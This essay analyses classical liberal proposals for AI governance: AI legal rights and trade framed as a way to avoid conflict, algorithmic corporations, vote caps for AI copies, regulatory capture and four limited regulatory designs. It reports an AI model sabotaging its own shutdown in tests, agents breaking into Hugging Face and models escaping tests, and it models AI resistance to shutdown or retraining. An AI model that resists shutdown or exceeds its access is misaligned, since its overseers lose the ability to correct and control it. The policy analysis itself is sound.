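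Patel thinks people start in a strong bargaining position because they own the chips, factories and money. AI-run firms could build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. Firms that stayed within the law would therefore outcompete those that left, unless the rules were too onerous. Patel fears that if large democracies make AI too hard to use, growth will move to a country with hardly any taxes or oversight.

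This argument also implies a limit on what people can collect. Suppose an AI-run firm can earn 100 in a rich democracy and 60 in the desert. It gains by staying as long as taxes and rules cost it less than 40. Once robots can build factories as good as the leased ones, the firm might earn 95 in the desert, and the democracy could then take only 5 unless it could stop the firm from leaving.

Patel calls it naive to rely instead on making every AI system love humanity enough to give up all its gains. He says Peru would not negotiate with China by trying to make every Chinese leader fall in love with it. One critic calls this partly a straw man, because developers should obviously try to build systems that care about what people value. They can also offer incentives in case the training fails. An AI system that faithfully serves its owner needs no rights of its own, because the law can punish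 the owner.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to trade

In their law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also wrote *Liberalism Forever*, explain why present law might lead AI systems with their own goals to fight people. An AI system today is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it. The system can pursue its existing goals only by resisting, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

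The payoffs below are only an illustration. Each cell lists people's payoff first, and an attack by people means permanently disabling the AI system.

| Without trade | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both get a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would change little, because the AI system already expects people to shut it down. They also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would work, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would help one side only by making the other worse off.

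They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. No court could enforce a promise between people and AI systems not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI system might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Both sides gain from each bargain, and both would lose the gains from future bargains if they went to war.

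Suppose trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side, and each year there is a 90 per cent chance that it will continue for another. Its total expected value to each side is 5, which raises the payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 8. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5, so a side that expects the other to stay peaceful should do the same.

Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. If trade were worth ten times as much, just over 2 per cent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, which would make peace much easier to sustain.

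*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a model in which peace is possible only while an AI system would lose by confronting people. If the system would gain or break even, people do best to strike first, and conflict is the only equilibrium.

Giving AI systems rights would also make it possible to impose duties on them, since a system that owns property could lose it for fraud or violence. Some experts worry that rights would make it illegal to shut down an AI system in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that legal systems routinely resolve conflicts between human rights and could balance AI rights against human safety in the same way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can shut down an AI system temporarily without permanently harming it, so doing this may not conflict with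 its rights.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a much stronger right, under which each AI system would have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. This might reassure the system, but it would also stop courts from taking the property it has most reason to protect.

### Finding out which AI system did it

A court can penalise an AI system only if it can identify the system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

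Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification means tracing an action to a responsible person. "Thick" identification means working out which AI systems share a set of goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for Betty's crimes, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, courts must punish both to deter them.

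AI copies could resemble either pair of twins. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the models may also have been reacting to a dramatic prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about how copies would treat one another in business.

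The proposed solution is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and make contracts, and victims could sue it. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could give other systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public register would let a bank check these permissions and let investigators trace the human owner. Any action taken with a valid permission would count as the company's own, so the bank wouldn't have to decide whether two copies of an AI system were the same agent.

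Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from the managers' incentives. A manager trying to book a flight to Istanbul would not give full control of the company's money to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen. Managers that shared control carelessly would run out of money and could no longer buy computing power. The surviving companies should therefore have fairly coherent goals and respond to fines much as ordinary companies do.

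By default, the human owners would have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. This brings back the judgment-proof problem, because people could run risky A-corps with very little money in them. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if it proved necessary, and they note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital.

The A-corp also gives AI systems less security than the peace argument requires. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that its human owners could take all its money as dividends and close it. They suggest that owners of successful companies might pay AI managers a salary in assets that the managers could use for their own goals. But an AI system that depends on its owner's generosity has less to lose from a conflict than one with a legal claim to its earnings.

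Voluntary registration would miss many of the agents that matter most. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer prefers agents that nobody can trace. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant public actions, and require businesses to check them, as banks check new customers. A narrower version would cover only risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

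### When taking pays better than trading

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between people and AI systems could remain worthwhile for longer than many expect, because people may keep a comparative advantage in some work. Goldstein and Salib also respond to the worry that parties who only want as many resources as possible will have nothing to trade. They say that one civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in computing, and that new inventions would let both do more with the same resources. This is a good reply when each side has something useful to contribute, but people might have few inventions to offer a far more capable AI system.

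For trade to keep the peace, it must also be worth more to AI systems than what they could gain by force, minus what they would lose by fighting. If a person's work is worth $100 a year and the land that feeds her could earn $5,000 a year under solar panels, taking the land is worth fifty times as much as her work.

AI systems might still leave her land alone because they need the law to deal with one another. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that profit from an orderly economy to help stop any that turn to violence. *Against Coercion* likewise predicts that AI systems will value legal protection against each other. A system that expects newer ones to overtake it has especially good reason to support property rights for the weak.

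A legal system can protect its strongest members and exclude others. In 1832 Georgia held lotteries to distribute Cherokee land to white settlers, while its courts enforced the settlers' property rights. People would be somewhat safer if they and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts and registers, because cancelling people's claims would then cast doubt on the AI systems' claims too.

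### Changing the law instead of breaking it

An AI system that dislikes a tax may be able to remove it legally. One reader of Patel's argument suggests that AI systems would at least sue over a tax that supported people, and that the more likely danger is that they would change the system rather than leave it. Unlike human taxpayers, AI systems can't expect to become pensioners themselves.

Suppose AI companies pay $1 trillion a year to support people, and a $20 billion lobbying campaign has a one-in-ten chance of cutting those payments by a quarter. The companies' expected gain in the first year alone is $25 billion, which is more than the campaign costs, and no one has to break the law. Barnett might well accept the result as a peaceful transfer of power, but the people whose support was cut would have little reason to accept it.

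Patel points out that laws with roots in the 1780s still govern Apple, a company nobody then could have imagined. A critic replies that the government that regulates Apple still depends on human workers for its power. The critic also doubts that owning capital will protect people, and expects many of them to give up control willingly under the influence of a culture shaped by AI.

Rights for AI systems could still be worthwhile, since lobbying by AI systems would be much better than a war with them. But the rights that keep AI systems peaceful would also give them money to spend on politics, so people's incomes would be secure only if people kept control of legislation.

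### One vote per copy

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights for the peace argument to work. Others may demand those rights on moral grounds, so they also consider how a democracy could grant them. They argue that markets can cope with AI systems being easy to copy, because a single trader with an algorithm can already direct millions of transactions a day. Elections are harder to protect, since a developer can make many copies of a system and choose their political preferences.

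If running a copy of an AI system long enough to vote cost $10, 150 million votes would cost $1.5 billion. Four technology companies invested more than a hundred times that sum in the third quarter of 2026. A leader could then win by pleasing whoever paid for the copies, and would have little reason to supply public goods to anyone else.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that a democracy might deny the vote to AI systems designed to do a particular person's bidding, because their votes would duplicate that person's. Officials would then have to judge which systems had preferences of their own. Excluding every AI system would avoid the need for such judgments and would require no new law where only citizens can vote. But if AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally, which Goldstein and Salib leave open, excluding them all would subject a large population to laws it had no part in making.

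A cap could instead limit AI systems to a fixed share of the total vote, so that extra copies would take influence only from other AI systems. The cap would have to be low, because if people split 52 to 48, a united AI bloc with 10 per cent of the vote could make the less popular side win, while a bloc with 3 per cent could not. Whoever controlled the most copies could still control the bloc.

Limits on copying would address the cause more directly, but they would sacrifice much of AI's economic value unless they applied only to copies registered to vote. Goldstein and Salib also mention random variation in copies' political views. If a million copies voted as randomly as coin tosses, one side would typically lead by only about a thousand votes, so buying copies would achieve little. But somebody would still have to choose the range of views. They also suggest installing basic liberal values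 in new AI systems, which would require even more trust in whoever defined those values.

An ordinary majority could repeal any of these rules, so Goldstein and Salib would put many of them in the constitution. Suppose AI systems have 10 per cent of the vote and all want a higher cap. They would need the support of about 44 per cent of human voters under simple majority rule, and about 63 per cent if the change required two-thirds of all votes. The higher threshold would also make mistakes harder to correct, for example if most people came to believe that the cap treated AI systems unjustly.

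Goldstein and Salib argue that all parties should prefer such limits if buying votes is costly, has an uncertain outcome and could destroy the benefits of democracy. This argument is plausible while nobody knows who would win, but an owner with far more computing power than everyone else might prefer to take the risk.

A liberal can support all these measures, but together they go well beyond minimal regulation, because a compulsory register of AI agents and constitutional limits on AI voters are substantial rules specific to AI. Libertarians could avoid most of them by leaving AI systems as property without votes, but those systems would then lack the contracts and property rights that were supposed to make peace worthwhile for them.

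## Government failure and the forms a limited regime could take

Every remedy considered so far, from antitrust law to a register of AI agents, needs a government that can design it well and wants to. In *Critics of Free Markets Strike Out*, Henderson says he knows of no laissez-faire economist who believes that markets work perfectly. These economists argue that governments usually do worse, because officials have bad incentives, poor information and little reason to improve it. Henderson was writing about Argentina's economy, and whether the argument holds for AI depends on the harm and on the agency that would deal with it.

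### Why regulators go wrong

Public choice is the branch of economics that treats officials, politicians and voters as people with their own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a licensing rule would keep new competitors out of the AI market and cost each of 100 million customers $10 a year. If five established developers shared that money equally, each would gain $200 million a year and could spend heavily on lobbying for the rule, while a customer with $10 at stake would have little reason to read the bill.

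Companies can influence regulation without bribing anyone. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that companies also gain influence by knowing more than their regulators, hiring former officials and helping decide which problems get attention.

Voters could correct the officials, but they have little reason to learn how. If better AI policy would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, studying the candidates' AI policies is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. This understates the motives of the many people who vote out of duty or concern for others, but people can have those motives without knowing what a safety audit should include.

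Even well-meaning officials can misjudge a fast-moving technology. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock say the cutoff would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, so it exaggerates how cheap such models had become. Still, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the cutoff.

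Regulators can buy a car and crash it to test its safety. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that they can't do the equivalent with the most advanced AI models, which cost too much for outsiders to reproduce. Most of what governments know about these models is what companies choose to tell them.

AI could also increase the number of groups that want to influence a regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries less about AI companies than about lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals whose work AI threatens. A single powerful AI agency would give them all one place to lobby. Accountants, for example, might ask for a rule that a licensed accountant must check every tax return an AI system prepares. That would save some accountants' jobs at their customers' expense.

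Ball also wrote in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. AI companies' 2026 request for an antitrust exemption may be an exception.

### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

Capture can produce weak rules as well as strict ones. A developer may welcome a federal duty to publish a safety plan if the same law cancels stricter state duties. This overriding of state law by federal law is called pre-emption, and much of the industry's lobbying in 2026 was about it.

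CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Legislators who doubt the estimate need their own economist to produce a better one.

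The lobbyists did not always win. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it anyway.

In Utah, by contrast, a bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days failed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, and the White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill's failure suited developers, but the letter doesn't prove that they asked the White House to oppose it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

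Companies have also put money into elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. Stigler's theory works best when the companies in an industry want the same rules, but AI companies disagree about how much regulation there should be.

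In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. When voters care this much, siding openly with the industry is risky for politicians, but voters offer less protection against capture in the details of legislation. For example, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, and hardly any voter could say which state laws that phrase would cancel.

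### A state monopoly on advanced AI

Ball fears a state monopoly on frontier AI, which he considers worse than a captured agency. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he predicts that once national-security officials realise how powerful frontier AI is, they will try to keep it for themselves and whoever they consider worthy. He says this would give the government an unprecedented tool of tyranny and deprive everyone else of AI's benefits. A state monopoly would also be harder to restrain than a private one, because the same government runs the police and the antitrust authorities.

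His main evidence is a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. Winter and Bullock say the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. But they add that people might want the government to have these powers in a real emergency. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials might need to keep it out of the defence industry or make its developer change it.

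Minimal regulation of AI does not remove this danger, because emergency powers and export controls would remain even if legislators repealed every law specific to AI. No such law authorised the export controls that cut off two Anthropic models in June.

Ball therefore thinks people who distrust the state should help define its role in advance. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants governments to have "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". One reader of Ball's essay worries that even a light review of new models could become full control under a later administration. A statute can limit such a review, but the limits will hold only if courts enforce them against the security agencies.

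Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk. They suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that do badly in tests of whether the systems refuse illegal orders. This would restrain the state without restricting what private developers build.

### Four limited designs

Four designs are meant to address the worst risks without creating a powerful central regulator. The simplest requires developers to disclose what they are doing. Ball would have private bodies certify developers who volunteer. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes requiring developers to hire a private regulator. Under Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", the government would build up its expertise now and leave most rules for later.

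| Design | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What happens on failure | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | The legislature says what to disclose, and developers write their own safety plans | Officials, researchers, journalists and employees | Penalties for hiding or misstating something | Developers write vague plans, or lobby for a weak duty that overrides stronger ones |
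| Private governance | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, which a government commission supervises | The developer loses its protection from lawsuits | Developers choose the most lenient body |
| Regulatory markets | The government sets goals, and private regulators turn them into requirements | Private regulators, which the government supervises | Penalties for the developer, and loss of licence for a bad regulator | Private regulators compete on leniency, or lobbyists weaken the goals |
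| Radical optionality | The legislature and agencies, mostly later | Government experts and independent evaluators | The government can bring in stricter rules | Companies keep agencies short of money, or officials misuse their new capacity |

### Disclosure and registration

Disclosure addresses an information failure, since customers, insurers and legislators can't judge a developer's precautions without knowing what they are. The state laws cost little because they mostly make developers publish plans like those they already produced voluntarily. But a developer may still weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new one, so disclosure alone doesn't stop developers from competing by cutting precautions. It also doesn't help a bankrupt company pay its victims.

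Some information is too sensitive to publish, but developers can report it privately to the government. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring such reports, and Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending an email every few months. Companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

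Employees are another source of information about risks. California's new law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk if their job is to manage such risks, but most of their colleagues have only the older protection for people who report illegal acts. That may not be enough, because, as Winter and Bullock point out, it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

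Hadfield wants developers to register their most advanced models confidentially before deploying them. They would report a model's size, the data they trained it on, the tests they ran and the dangers they know of, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. The scheme would also reach foreign developers, who couldn't sell to those businesses without registering.

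Because buyers would keep checking the register, the government could also stop a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Hadfield sees this as a useful off-switch. It also turns a disclosure duty into something close to a licence and would give the security agencies the power Ball worries about. A liberal could support the register on the condition that a court must approve any suspension within a few days.

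### Ball's private regulators

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature creates a commission that licenses several private bodies. Each body writes its own safety standards and audits its clients every year. A developer that passes gets protection from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with other basic services. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds and sells spring water that gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with it. The phone company comparison is helpful for ordinary crimes, but a phone company can't easily tell which calls are fraudulent, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse requests for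 help with biological weapons.

The protection would not have helped OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, because no customer had misused them. Ball argues that lawsuits should still be allowed over some harms, and his example is an OpenAI model that escapes a test and starts defrauding people.

Because the scheme is voluntary, it attracts the companies with the most to lose. Suppose criminals have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using a company's model to do $5 trillion of damage, and the victims would certainly win in court. A company worth $800 billion stands to lose $800 million a year on average, so it would willingly pay for certification. A start-up worth $20 million stands to lose only $20,000 a year and would not pay $1 million for an audit, although its model is just as dangerous. Ball expects reputation to help, since banks and hospitals may insist on certified suppliers,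 but that won't influence a developer that gives its model away.

Certification would also remove much of the large company's existing incentive to be careful, so the private body's standards would have to replace it. Ball suggests a legislature could limit full protection from lawsuits to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. This would suit a liberal who wants lawsuits to deter the worst harms.

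To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would strip all its clients of protection. Careful developers would then have a reason to leave a negligent body. But if one body certified most of the industry, the commission might not dare to revoke its licence.

### Private regulators that developers must hire

Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets also uses competing private regulators, but it would require every developer the law covers to hire one. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might require that a model give terrorists no more help in building a biological weapon than existing tools do, and let private regulators work out how to test this. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in better tests, which no agency could afford to develop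 alone.

Clark and Hadfield discuss two cases in which private oversight failed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and could switch agencies if they disliked the ratings. American aviation authorities let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. They draw more encouraging lessons from private certification of medical devices and from British legal services.

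Hadfield also compares her proposal with FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA has no competitors, so closing it would be very disruptive. In a regulatory market, the government could more easily close one bad regulator because developers would have others to choose from.

She argues that capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency, because a private regulator that fails to meet the government's goals loses all its business. This works only if the government notices the failure. If the goal is to make self-driving cars safer than human drivers, accident figures will soon reveal a bad regulator, but catastrophes are too rare to provide such evidence. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent under a good regulator and 1 per cent under a lax one, the chance of five years without a disaster is 99.5 per cent under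 the good regulator and still 95 per cent under the lax one.

Leniency can therefore be profitable. If a private regulator earns an extra $20 million a year by being lenient, and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $500 million licence after a disaster, its leniency costs it an average of only $5 million a year. To make leniency unprofitable, the government would need a better than 4 per cent chance each year of catching it. Hadfield expects rival regulators to report one another's false claims, which would help, but the government would still need experts who could tell a good test from a bad one.

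Both private schemes can reduce externalities more directly than disclosure. Only the compulsory version can restrain every competitor in a safety race, but it goes beyond minimal regulation because a developer can't operate without a private regulator's approval.

### Building expertise and deferring rules

Winter and Bullock conclude that a government would still need a competent office to license and supervise private regulators. They would spend an almost unlimited amount of money preparing such offices. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would justify the cost many times over.

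Winter and Bullock want better-paid government experts, more testing of models, and a reserve of private specialists officials could call in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they think even that is far too little. Ball doubts that Congress will pay, citing the office that enforces chip export controls, which has outdated computers and too little money even though both parties support its work.

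The government could also write rules that take effect only under certain conditions. For example, a law could require independent audits once a model can shut down a simulated power grid in an official test. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever do this gives up little by agreeing to the law. But lobbyists would have a strong incentive to influence the test.

A public-choice economist would object to giving any agency almost unlimited money, because it would never have to show that a programme was worth its cost. Winter and Bullock discuss a related objection, that regulators with new powers will look for ways to use them. They reply that testing models and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Such supervision is less reassuring when the politicians themselves are abusing their power.

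Radical optionality mainly addresses the government's own ignorance. It doesn't reduce a market failure until somebody uses the expertise it builds, and deferring rules could leave legislators to regulate much richer and more powerful companies.

None of the four designs addresses lost wages or concentrated ownership. Those problems need taxes, transfers and competition law. Capture is a danger there too, because shareholders with billions at stake will lobby over a tax on AI profits.

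### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. California and New York are at the disclosure step of the scale of regulation, although New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two California bills introduced in 2025 aimed for higher steps. SB 813 would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence in court, much as Ball suggests. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would make it easier to check an auditor's independence but would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

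The White House Accord looks like the audit step. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in September to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could ease information failures if the auditors are independent, but it is voluntary, so it does not move the United States up the scale. It also sets no legal limit on what the president's overseer may ask of the companies, which could suit an administration that prefers informal pressure to rules.

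The European Union has gone further than minimal regulation. Its code of practice calls for detailed safety reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of such models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model. These powers address externalities as well as information failures.

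Federal attempts to override state laws have so far relied on the executive branch. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

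Congress has moved away from broad pre-emption. In June a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the override. July's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules only on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A rewrite by Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, would make even these federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, but she had not released the full text by the end of November.

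At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said he would bring his Utah bill back. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, gave an example of the problems such experiments cause, saying that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Keith (2026) reports both arguments in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

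Hayek's case for trial and error supports Fiefia's position while nobody knows which rules work. Schruers's point becomes stronger once the states have found out which ones do, or if their rules conflict. Winter and Bullock sensibly suggest that Congress decide on a federal rule before overriding the state laws it would replace. They say the United States has always done this with new technologies. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it overrode state rules first, replacing them might take many years.

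### A conservative objection

Some conservatives think classical liberalism itself is the problem. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues that classical liberals want the state to leave business alone because they believe free enterprise makes everyone richer and government control leads to tyranny. But some leaders of the AI industry predict that their technology will create a permanent underclass. Many in the industry have read Nick Bostrom, who described how the winner of an AI race might form a "singleton", a single decision-making power over the whole world. If these leaders and Bostrom are right, leaving AI companies alone could produce the poverty and tyranny that the policy was supposed to prevent.

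Compact takes its evidence from Ball, who admits that as a classical liberal he is intrigued by AI taking over core functions of the state, but that as a conservative he fears any "top-down" project to remake the world. Ball replied that he does not expect a singleton. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He said that much of it was done to people rather than by them, and that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it, but that it turned out for the better.

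Compact relies heavily on the predictions of AI executives, who have reasons to exaggerate the power of what they sell. And if many companies compete, no one is directing the change from the top. But a classical liberal can't dismiss the objection just because the companies are private. The usual liberal reason to fear a world government is that nobody could resist it or leave, and this would be equally true of a company that had beaten all its competitors and no longer needed workers.

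A person who stopped buying the computer would still be ruled by it if other people's purchases had paid for that rule, although one reader of the article joked that consumers will simply stop buying the computer if being ruled by it is bad.
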